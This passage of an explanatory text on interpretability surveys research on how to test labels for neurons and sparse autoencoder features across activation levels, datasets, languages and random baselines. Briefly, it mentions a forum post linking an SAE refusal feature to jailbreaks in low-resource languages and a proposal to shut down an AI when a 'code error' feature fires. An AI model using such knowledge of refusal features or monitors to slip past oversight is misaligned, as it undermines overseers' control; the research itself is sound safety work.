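La Rosa and colleagues found this by running the same search on untrained networks, where every band got labels of this kind. They called a band "unspecialized" if its label looked like the ones from untrained networks. In the trained network, the lowest band was unspecialized in 93% of neurons and the second lowest in 37%, but the higher bands almost never were. Anyone scoring labels by band should run a similar control, because a high score in the lowest band may not be evidence about the neuron.

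In a second network, where activations could also be negative, the band around zero was unspecialized in 95% of neurons, but the most negative band was unspecialized in only 5%. If a unit can have strong negative activations, the researcher needs to test the label on those too.

La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the highest activations. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that lower activations are much messier, because five labels give five chances to find something unrelated. If each band had an independent 31% chance, about 84% of neurons would qualify. The judgments were also subjective, as the paper acknowledges.

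### Different concepts at different levels in language models

Some language-model neurons also respond to different subjects at different activation levels. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran several models on texts that people had already sorted into categories. For each category, a neuron's activations formed roughly a bell curve. In the neurons most active for a category, the curves for different categories often had different centers and overlapped only a little.

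To test whether these ranges matter, they tried to make a model fail on one category without affecting the others. They set many neurons to zero, either always or only when a neuron's activation fell within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target category. On a dataset with 14 categories of encyclopedia article, both methods cut GPT-2's accuracy on the target category by about 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 15 points when they removed whole neurons and by less than 2 when they removed only the range.

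Removing fewer activations usually does less damage, so the important result is that the damage to the target barely shrank. But the researchers had trained this copy of GPT-2 to sort the same categories, and they made the changes just before its final layer, where the categories should be easiest to tell apart. In a Llama model without that training, removing only the ranges still lowered the other categories' scores by 66 points, compared with 91 for removing whole neurons, so the ranges for different categories must overlap a good deal.

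The shift in meaning can be small. One neuron's middle range contained business news, while its upper end leaned toward technology but still included a business story about Oracle's sales.

*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that a neuron's examples increasingly belong to the same category as activation rises. This matches the pattern in vision networks and helps explain why a label written from the strongest activations looks convincing.

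### Sparse autoencoder features at weak activations

SAE features are meant to avoid the mixtures of concepts that make neurons hard to label, and the evidence suggests they partly succeed. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found less overlap between concepts in SAEs than in the models they were trained on. But labels for SAE features also get less accurate as activation falls.

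*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes SAEs trained on a very small language model. One feature responds to Arabic script, which a program can identify from the characters alone. When the feature's activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were.

Arabic makes up 0.13% of the dataset's tokens, so the 25% among the weakest activations is almost 200 times the base rate. The label is still informative for these activations, though it is wrong about most individual tokens.

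A good label can look bad at lower activations because the test is too rigid. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues used a program that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The program often disagreed with the feature at lower activations, but when the researchers read the examples, the feature had responded correctly in all but two. The program had rejected "TGG AGT", for instance, because of the space. Weak activations often involve less typical examples, which a rigid test is more likely to misclassify.

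To study more typical features, one of the researchers rated samples from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a rating above 8 meant "quite interpretable". Samples from higher levels fitted the overall label better. The ratings were one person's judgment, but they avoided the usual mistake of covering only the top examples. The researchers noted that many neurons seem to respond to one thing if you look only at their strongest activations.

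In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) repeated the exercise on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose four features with simple labels and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating examples of each, from 0 for text unrelated to the label to 3 for text that the label described cleanly. The strongest activations all fitted their labels well, but ratings fell as activation weakened.

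One of these features had the label "the Golden Gate Bridge". Nearly all its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Another responded strongly to trains, tunnels and ferries, and weakly to instructions about which holes to put parts through.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for this decline. The activation might reflect the model's confidence that something is present, or how typical an example it is. The SAE might have separated two features badly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at lower activations. If the feature responds most strongly to typical examples, a broader label such as "landmarks, especially the Golden Gate Bridge" might be enough, but changing the label can't fix a badly separated feature.

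### Whether weak activations matter

Interference is the most disputed explanation for weak activations. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, so the directions for different features overlap slightly, and text about one feature can weakly activate another. If weak activations are only interference, a label can reasonably ignore them. Templeton and colleagues expected very weak activations to be "not especially meaningful", and pointed out that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most.

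*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the Golden Gate label describes only a small part of what the feature does. From Anthropic's graph, the post estimates that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations were strong enough for the label to fit. At the median activation, Claude's rating was "irrelevant". The post also criticizes Anthropic for showing examples from evenly spaced activation levels without giving the share of activations at each.

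Another researcher replied to the post, agreeing that small activations matter but saying that removing them affects the model's loss less than removing large ones. This researcher proposed weighting by activation, the second choice of *e*<sub>b</sub> above. Bricken and colleagues had done something similar for the Arabic feature and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic text.

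The two sides are partly answering different questions. Weak activations can have a large combined effect even if each one has little, because there are so many of them. In the weather example, if effect is proportional to activation, a sentence in the top band has nine times the effect of one in the bottom band. But the top band supplies only 4% of the total effect, while the two lowest bands supply 61%.

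For neurons, there is direct evidence that lower activations affect the output. In addition to the ResNet-50 results, La Rosa and colleagues masked one band of activations at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. It changed for 9.7% of images when they masked the lowest band, and for 11.6% to 13.8% when they masked any other band. But masking only the strongest 0.5% of activations changed the prediction for 12.9% of images, so those activations have a large effect for their number.

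The evidence that SAE features' weak activations are unnecessary is less direct. Templeton and colleagues report that setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's copy of the model's activations much worse. But the standard measure of copying error squares the differences, so small activations count for very little. In the weather example, the lowest band accounts for 27% of the sum of activations but only 7% of the sum of their squares. A small rise in copying error therefore doesn't show that the model's output would stay the same.

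Bricken and colleagues argue that larger activations have larger effects, which in their one-layer model follows almost directly from the arithmetic. They acknowledge having no conclusive argument for larger models. Haider and colleagues report that removing only a range of an SAE feature's activations damages other concepts less than removing the whole feature. This suggests that some activations outside the range matter for those concepts.

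How much this matters depends on how someone will use the label. The LessWrong post gives the example of shutting an AI down whenever a "code error" feature activates, which would cause many false alarms. Raising the activation threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real errors. With the weather unit, an alarm with a threshold of 6 would go off for 500 sentences, 400 of them about bad weather, but would miss the other 1,600 sentences about bad weather. The label "bad weather" is fairly accurate above that threshold, so a researcher who keeps it should state the threshold with it.

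### Writing labels from the whole range

Researchers can avoid some of these failures by reading weaker examples before they write the label. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, labels written from a broader sample covered more of what activated the feature but sometimes described the strongest examples less well. A single short phrase that has to cover every activation will probably describe some of them less well, which is a reason to allow a second phrase for the weaker ones.

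That phrase should reflect what the researcher finds in the weaker examples. For channel 136, "snow and skiing, and more weakly dogs" is more informative than either "snow" or "dogs" alone. If the weaker examples look no different from inactive ones, the researcher can restrict the label to activations above a threshold instead of broadening it to cover noise.

Either way, the revised label needs new test examples from every band it claims to cover.

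## Testing the label on other datasets

A label that fits a unit's activations at every level in one dataset can still fail in another. The invented weather unit's label fit a year of newspaper reports, but in novels the unit's top sentences were about family quarrels. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that real neurons often behave this way in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

### A neuron with three different labels

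BERT can turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron in the model's final layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran sentences from four text datasets through BERT and found the sentences in each dataset that activated each neuron most strongly. The datasets were novels, ordinary Wikipedia text, questions from the website Quora, and a question-answering dataset that draws on Wikipedia.

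In one corpus, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In another, they described historical events and gave dates. In the novels, they followed a third pattern. Anyone who used just one of these corpora would probably have written a confident label, and held-out sentences from the same corpus would probably have confirmed it.

To find out how common this is, annotators read sets of sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Each set contained either the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, the sentences with the highest activations along a random direction in activation space, or random sentences. The annotators didn't know which kind of set they were reading.

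| Source of the sentences | Number tested | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The 14% is how often two people will both see a pattern where there is none. That rate is too high to ignore but far too low to explain the 80% for neurons, so most of the patterns seen in neurons must reflect something real about how BERT arranges sentences.

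Neurons did no better than random directions, which agrees with the 2013 result for image networks. But the groups were too small to rule out a difference of up to about 20 percentage points.

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. A neuron with one consistent meaning would have had one.

### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that annotators see patterns too readily, as they did with the random sentences. The other two concern the geometry of the embeddings and work together.

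The four corpora occupy different regions of embedding space, so a simple classifier can identify which corpus a sentence came from. Within each region, sentences that are close together tend to have similar meanings. When a researcher picks a direction and takes the sentences from one corpus that are furthest along it, they come from the edge of that corpus's region. Many of them will be close together and so share a topic, but the sentences at the edge of another corpus's region are elsewhere in the space and will have a different topic.

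Similarly, someone who only had a map of Norway might conclude that "east" means "Arctic", because Norway's easternmost towns are Arctic ports. They could find the mistake by checking a map of Portugal, where the easternmost towns are near the Spanish border.

The researchers also calculated a locality score, which measures how close together a set of top sentences is in embedding space. If the sentences all come from one small neighborhood, their shared topic may be weak evidence about the direction as a whole.

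This led them to distinguish three kinds of concept:

- A global concept holds along a direction in any text.
- A dataset-level concept holds along the direction in one corpus but not in others.
- A local concept describes only a cluster of similar sentences that happens to lie at the far end.

Reading examples at lower activations should expose a local concept, because the topic disappears outside the cluster. A dataset-level concept can fit the whole range of activations in its own corpus, so exposing it requires a second corpus.

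Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global concepts by checking whether individual words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend across all four corpora.

That 1.9% is small but probably not a coincidence. If the trends in the four corpora were unrelated, fewer than 1% of pairs would have a trend in all four, since 0.30<sup>4</sup> is 0.008. This calculation is rough, because some words may be more likely to show trends in every corpus. Still, it suggests that some global directions exist, although they are rare. Only 6% to 8% of the trends in any one corpus held in all four.

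### How far the BERT result reaches

The annotation covered 25 neurons in the last layer of one model. It also used one embedding per sentence, whereas most current labels describe how a unit responds to individual tokens. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and saw similar results. They encouraged others to repeat the work, but nobody seems to have replicated it directly.

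The closest follow-up on BERT, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023), addressed a different question. It used an optimization program to construct the input that most activated each of 924 neurons from all 12 layers. Each input was a list of numbers that didn't have to match any real word. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most activating real word, or about 3% as much.

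Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single words don't capture what these neurons encode. They may be right, but their result is little evidence about whether a label works on ordinary text. The constructed inputs lie in a different part of the input space from real words, so BERT would never encounter them in use. They also tested words one at a time, outside sentences.

Some neurons may be less vulnerable than the ones in the BERT study. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that make a model more likely to produce one particular next token, and argues that these should behave consistently in any context. The paper takes its text from the Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of those datasets.

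This count takes very little effort and can give an early warning, because a label whose examples all come from one source needs checking on others. Finding more than one source is only weak evidence that the label applies more widely. If nine of the top ten sentences come from news reports and one comes from a novel, the label still mostly describes news reports.

### Labeling the same image neurons with two datasets

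In image networks, researchers can test more neurons for dataset dependence because some photograph collections come with the objects already marked. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and labeled it twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). They used NetDissect, a program that labels each neuron with the marked object that has the highest IoU, the score that Mu and Andreas also used on pixels.

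For 123 neurons, both datasets gave a label that passed NetDissect's usual cutoff, an IoU of 0.04. The paper's appendix lists 69 of these with very different labels, though the main text gives the number as 60. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

A neuron could respond to both pool tables and horses, in which case each label would be incomplete but not wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by scoring both labels on both datasets and found that only seven of the 69 neurons responded to both concepts above the cutoff.

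That test probably misses many cases, because the two datasets use different names for the same things. In 18 of the 69 cases, the Pascal label was "bus", "train" or "airplane", and its score on ADE20k was exactly zero. But ADE20k uses the labels "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane", so the zeros probably come from the difference in names rather than from the neurons. Two of these neurons were labeled "car" in ADE20k and "bus" in Pascal, and may respond to vehicles in general.

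Other pairs name things that often appear together, such as "sea" and "boat", so the share of neurons whose behavior really differs is probably lower than 69 out of 123. But a reader who saw only "pool table" or only "horse" would still have the wrong idea about neuron 239.

Some of the differences come from the images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A program can only choose a label that appears often enough in the dataset, and it can't tell apart two things that always appear together.

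Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar problems when they explained the network's predictions instead of its neurons. One method explains each kind of scene as a weighted list of objects. The list for cornfields included dogs when the method used the Pascal dataset, but not when it used ADE20k.

They also used each dataset to find a direction in activation space for each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling". Each direction identified its concept well in the dataset it came from, but the two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A researcher therefore shouldn't treat either direction as the network's one direction for "ceiling". The low similarity doesn't prove that the network represents ceilings in two ways, since many different directions can separate images with ceilings from images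 without them.

### Sparse autoencoder features in other languages

Translation is a convenient way to test a label because it changes the text but roughly preserves the meaning. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried this on an SAE feature labeled "mentions of living rooms". In English, the feature separated texts that contained the phrase from texts that didn't with an AUC of 0.99. After they translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64.

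They then tested translations of "living room" in 15 other languages. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and the French one didn't activate it at all. An accurate label would have been "the English phrase 'living room'", but nobody could have learned that from English examples alone.

The same paper describes a feature whose automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. On a dataset about places, the feature identified Italian ones with an AUC of 0.989. The paper treats the label as wrong, but the feature may respond to Italian names, and its top examples may have happened to be Italian scientists. If so, this is another label that fits only one dataset.

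*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) is the largest test of this kind so far, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. Comparing the two versions tests the effect of changing the letters while keeping the words and meaning identical.

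Karne ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google with 62 layers. For each sentence, the study selected SAE features that were active on both the English original and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels on Neuronpedia described a subject and not a language or style. It then checked whether each feature was also active on other versions of the same sentence. These are the shares of cases in which it was not:

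| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. One feature, labeled "political leaders", was active on three of the four versions of a sentence about a leader called Hu, but not on the Cyrillic version.

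The fourfold difference comes partly from how Karne chose the features. All of them had already been active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, so they were likely to be active on another version in either language. They weren't chosen for being active on Serbian, so Karne describes the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem. At layer 53, features failed to activate on Cyrillic text 35% more often than on Latin text, and the meaning of the sentences can't explain this difference.

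Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text most common in the model's training. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in a large public crawl of the web, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%, most of it probably in the Latin alphabet. The miss rates rise in the same order. The explanation is plausible, but three languages aren't enough to establish the cause.

The study is better evidence about features than about labels. Leaving out the filter for subject labels changed almost nothing, and two different labeling models gave the same pattern. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature for athletes could count as a miss even if it was active on the word "skier" earlier in the sentence. For someone who wants to use the labels to monitor Serbian text, though, it matters little in practice whether the label or the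 feature is the source of the error.

The forum post *low resourced languages get jailbroken more can saes explain* gives a smaller, less convincing example. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google chat model, one feature was more active when the model refused English requests (p = 0.014), but the relationship reversed in Japanese. If someone tested thousands of unrelated features in English, about one in 70 would do this well by chance. If the author picked this feature for its high correlation in English, double dipping would be enough to explain why it failed in Japanese.

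### Features that work on one task but not another

Test results can also differ between datasets in the same language. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that show whether a question is answerable from the information the model has. They used SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions about them, to find these features, then tested the best ones on four other datasets, including one of yes-or-no questions and one of equations in which some variables had no value.

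The best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD. They did well on the equations and poorly on the yes-or-no questions, and only a few worked on the other two datasets. The researchers found good features for several of these datasets, but they differed from the SQuAD features. A researcher who used only SQuAD might have labeled the best feature "unanswerable questions", even though it responds to only some kinds of unanswerable questions.

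Heindrich and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the model's activations, without an SAE. These were just as inconsistent on new datasets, so the problem is not unique to SAEs. The researchers also mention an earlier study in which SAE features for detecting text about biological weapons sometimes worked well in other languages. That task depends mostly on specific words, which may make it easier.

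Testing a label on a second dataset can't reveal a feature that the SAE never learned, and what an SAE learns depends partly on its training text. The forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes a small chat model whose SAE, trained on web text, had no clear feature for refusing requests. A new SAE trained on chat text did better. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training SAEs on text that the language model itself wrote. This gave more consistent features across training runs than training on instruction datasets did, though the advantage over web text was smaller.

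### What resampling can and can't show

Yan and colleagues also developed a way to measure how much a label depends on the particular images in a dataset, using a standard statistical method called the bootstrap. A program builds a new dataset of the same size by drawing images at random from the original. It can draw the same image more than once, so the new dataset repeats some images and leaves out about 37% of the originals. The program then labels the neuron using the new dataset, and repeats the process 100 times.

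The result is a count of how often each label won. To get a set of plausible labels, the program starts with the most common one and keeps adding the next until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Yan and colleagues tested this with NetDissect and CLIP-Dissect on three image networks:

| Network | Method | Share of runs won by the most common label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
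|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50 | NetDissect | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | NetDissect | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | NetDissect | 27.8% | 7.0 |

These are averages over neurons. For NetDissect on ConvNeXt-Base, the most common label appeared in only about a quarter of the runs, so a researcher who ran the program once would usually get a label that most other runs did not produce. Checking this takes little extra time because the network only has to process each image once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs took about 30% longer than one.

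Yan and colleagues also give a guarantee that the set contains the right label. It assumes that the right label is one of the candidates and truly scores higher than the others by some margin. If the right label is missing from the set, at most five of the 100 runs can have chosen it. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of choosing it. If the runs are independent, the probability that five or fewer do so is:

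Σ<sub>i=0</sub><sup>5</sup> C(100, *i*) × 0.2<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.8<sup>100−*i*</sup> ≈ 0.00002

This is strong, given that each run is wrong 80% of the time. But the runs aren't independent, because they all reuse the same images. If the original dataset happens to favor a wrong label, most of the runs will too, and the right label may never appear.

The same limitation explains why resampling can't reveal that a label depends on its dataset. A resample of a year of newspaper reports contains only newspaper reports. All 100 runs could label the weather unit "bad weather" even if the unit also responds to family quarrels in novels. For BERT's neuron 221, resampling the novels would keep turning up the pattern from the novels, never songs.

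The bootstrap is still useful alongside a second dataset. If a researcher resamples each dataset separately and the two sets of labels don't overlap, the disagreement is unlikely to come from the choice of examples within each dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't do this, so some of the disagreements between ADE20k and Pascal may reflect the instability of NetDissect's labels within a single dataset.

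### Choosing a second dataset

Before testing a label on another dataset, a researcher has to know which dataset the label came from. A typical feature page on Neuronpedia lists the source of its examples as 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from a version of the Pile. That is about two million tokens, so a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 would have only about 20 activating tokens on which to base a label. More text from the Pile would supply more examples, but it wouldn't show whether the label holds on text from other sources.

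It is usually best to test a label on the kind of text or images where people will rely on it. If a company wants to use a feature to monitor customer conversations in Russian, it should test the label on those conversations, since success on English novels would be less relevant.

For general use, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a dataset that resembles the model's training data and suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They retrained only the last layer of their scene classifier on images from each new dataset to reproduce the original classifier's predictions. The retrained classifier matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k is closer to the training data. The figure was 89.3% for another network, whose test images were of the same kind as its training images.

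Testing a label on text that matches the training data isn't enough by itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues found different patterns across four corpora, even though two of them contained the kinds of text BERT was trained on, Wikipedia and novels. When the training data has several distinct parts, testing the label on each part separately is safer than testing it on a mixture, where the largest part will supply most of the examples.

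If the label fails on the second dataset, the researcher can't tell why by comparing two ordinary corpora, because they differ in too many ways. Novels, for example, differ from newspapers in subject, style, sentence length and period. Karne's method of changing one thing at a time is more informative. For the weather unit, a researcher could have a language model rewrite storm reports as scenes from a novel. If the unit stays inactive on those scenes, the style matters, and the lack of storms in novels doesn't explain the failure.

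The second dataset also has to contain enough of whatever the label describes. A label such as "dog" is much harder to test on ADE20k than on Pascal, because so few ADE20k images contain dogs. If the dataset has too few matching inputs, the researcher can search for more, as long as the search doesn't use the unit's activations.

Both datasets should have the same activation thresholds, because every dataset has a top ten, even one that barely activates the unit. If the weather unit reaches 10 on newspaper reports but never goes above 3 on novels, the family quarrels activate it only weakly, and the label could still be right for activations above 8. If the quarrels also reach 9 or 10, the label leaves out a large part of what the unit does.

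The researcher should then measure precision and recall on the second dataset. Suppose that sentences about storms activate the unit as reliably in novels as in the news, but most of the sentences in novels that activate it are about quarrels. The label's precision is unchanged but its recall has dropped, so "bad weather" is correct but incomplete. If sentences about storms in novels activate the unit no more often than other sentences do, the label applies only to newspapers, and the researcher should add that limit to it.

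The researcher could replace "bad weather" with a broader label that covers both datasets, such as "violent disturbances". The unit might respond to violent disturbances in general, or the phrase might only happen to fit both storms and quarrels. Since the researcher would have used both datasets to write the new label, they would need a third dataset to test it.

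## What a label that passes still does not show

Suppose the label "bad weather" passes every test so far. It fits held-out sentences, it works at low activations as well as high ones, and it holds in novels as well as newspapers. Three different claims are now easy to confuse:

- The label predicts when the unit activates.
- The unit reflects something the network learned in training.
- The network uses the unit to deal with bad weather, for example when it predicts the next word of a storm report.

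The tests in the earlier sections support only the first claim.

### Labeling networks that have learned nothing

One way to test the second claim is to run the whole labeling procedure on a network with random weights. If the labels score well there too, learning can't be the reason for their high scores.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained models from the Pythia family of language models with three random versions of each. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first random version had the model's weights from before training. The other two replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, one throughout the model and the other everywhere except the tables that convert tokens to numbers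 and back.

They trained SAEs on every version, had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether marked tokens fit a label. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Detection, which tests whether whole texts fit a label, gave a similar result.

A control kept the trained weights but fed the network fresh random noise in place of each token, so "storm" became a different list of numbers each time it appeared. The labels then scored close to chance, which showed that they could fail this test.

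The control also suggests why the random networks did so well. A random network still receives the same list of numbers every time "storm" appears in its input. Its layers scramble that list in much the same way each time, so an SAE can often find a direction that corresponds to the word.

A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature was learned in training. If 80% of features from trained networks passed a test and 80% from random networks did too, you couldn't tell from a pass which kind of network a feature came from.

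The result has exceptions. In the smallest models, random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer networks well. Another study, which used chess games, found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained network than from an untrained one. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is different because a rare word often corresponds to a meaningful concept, whereas useful ideas in chess needn't be rare.

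### What features of random networks respond to

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, using entropy:

H = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token *i*. The entropy is 0 for a feature that activates on a single token and 3 for one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens.

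Features of random networks tended to have low entropy at every layer, meaning most responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. Only the trained version of the largest model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels.

A label can be right even though the network learned nothing. One feature of a random network activated on the word "papers", and its label gave the fair description that "papers" often refers to written documents. Heap and colleagues suggest that such labels may faithfully describe what a random network does, which is simply to pass along structure that was already in the text.

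Other labels were worse. Another random feature activated on "Stark", as in Tony Stark, in all three of its strongest examples, but its label described people or entities with authority over something.

Entropy is easy to calculate because the researcher already has the activations. If all of the weather unit's activation falls on "storm", a random network could easily have produced a similar unit. If the activation is spread over "gale", "hail" and "drizzle", and the label still predicts it well, learning is a much better explanation. High entropy isn't enough without a good label, since the features in the noise control had high entropy too. "Storm", "storm" and "storms" can also count as three tokens, which gives an entropy of up to 1.6 bits even if the unit doesn't represent weather abstractly.

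### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomize part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs in which each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. Labels for these features were 87% accurate on a detection test, compared with 90% for labels of features from ordinary SAEs.

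The restricted SAEs also matched ordinary ones on a test of cause and effect, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. In this test, researchers copy some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

These results are less damaging than they look, because directions kept "close" to their random starts could still move a lot. Each direction needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it could still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction the model had learned. In the 2,304-dimensional space of one of the models, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the score on the Paris test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. They present their work as a criticism of current tests and don't conclude that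 SAEs fail.

The Paris test also provides little evidence about individual labels, because a program learns which features to copy, usually many at once, without using their labels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing a random baseline to suit the question, and argues that this needn't take much computation. With 20 random baselines, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05. Some baselines require only one run of the model, but a baseline for SAE features usually means training another SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs each took about 12 hours to train on one processor, so training 20 would take ten days. A researcher would do this once for a whole set of features, not for each label.

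### Swapping one activation for another

A unit can track a concept that the network handles somewhere else, much as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. To test the third claim, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and see what happens to the output.

Huang and colleagues explain one such test, the interchange intervention, using the example of a neuron labeled as responding to years. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researcher then runs "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and runs the 2023 prompt again with that activation in place of the neuron's own. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't control the answer to this question.

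That example illustrates the method, but the experiments used other tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense and converting miles to kilometers. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how confidently OpenAI's labels linked them to the relevant concept. They then swapped the activations of the top 1%, followed by larger shares up to 100%, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

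On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons labeled as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words. This last group had an advantage because the researchers used the test prompts to choose it. Still, its success shows that the swaps could work, so the labels' poor results weren't simply a failure of the swapping method.

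Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior as predicted. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons. These results cover only neurons in one old model, so they don't show what SAE features do.

A failed swap is hard to interpret. The network may spread the concept over many units, or another part may compensate for the change. The test may also use the wrong task, since a network could use a unit to compare years but not to add one to a year. A successful swap shows that the unit affects this task, but the network may have other ways to reach the same answer, and two incompatible explanations can both pass.

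To test the weather unit, a researcher could use the prompt "The forecast is for hail, so the match will probably be", which the model might complete with "canceled". With "sunshine" in place of "hail", the model might answer "played". If copying the unit's activation from the sunshine prompt into the hail prompt changes "canceled" to "played", that is some evidence that the model uses the unit to reason about weather.

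### Labels based on the unit's output

Researchers can also write the label from the unit's effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this:

- **Vocabulary projection** multiplies the unit's direction by the table that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every possible next token. A language model writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.
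- **Token change** runs the model on 32 short texts, sets the unit to a high activation, and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model writes the label from those tokens.

They compared these labels with ordinary ones based on top activating examples. For the output test, the model wrote some text with the unit amplified and some with each of two random units amplified. A judge then had to pick the text that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In one set of Gemma 2 SAEs, the judge picked the right text 49% of the time with ordinary labels, 57% with labels from vocabulary projection, and 55% with labels from token change. On a test of which inputs activate the unit, the ordinary labels usually did better. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

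The output test is partly circular for token change, because both the label and the test rely on the effects of amplifying the same unit. They use different prompts, but amplification may promote the same words regardless of the prompt. The test also fails to expose many labels that are too broad, because a broad label is often enough to tell the unit's text from that of two random units. Finally, a unit may have effects at an artificially high activation that it rarely has in normal use.

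A feature's effects on the output can reveal something that its inputs don't. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the labels based on inputs with those based on effects for 100 features. They judged that 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation.

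Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well a feature's inputs could be explained and how well its effects could be explained. A high fuzzing score therefore can't replace a test of effects. One of their features had no simple explanation in terms of inputs but made the model produce words about reputation.

### Choosing features that change the output

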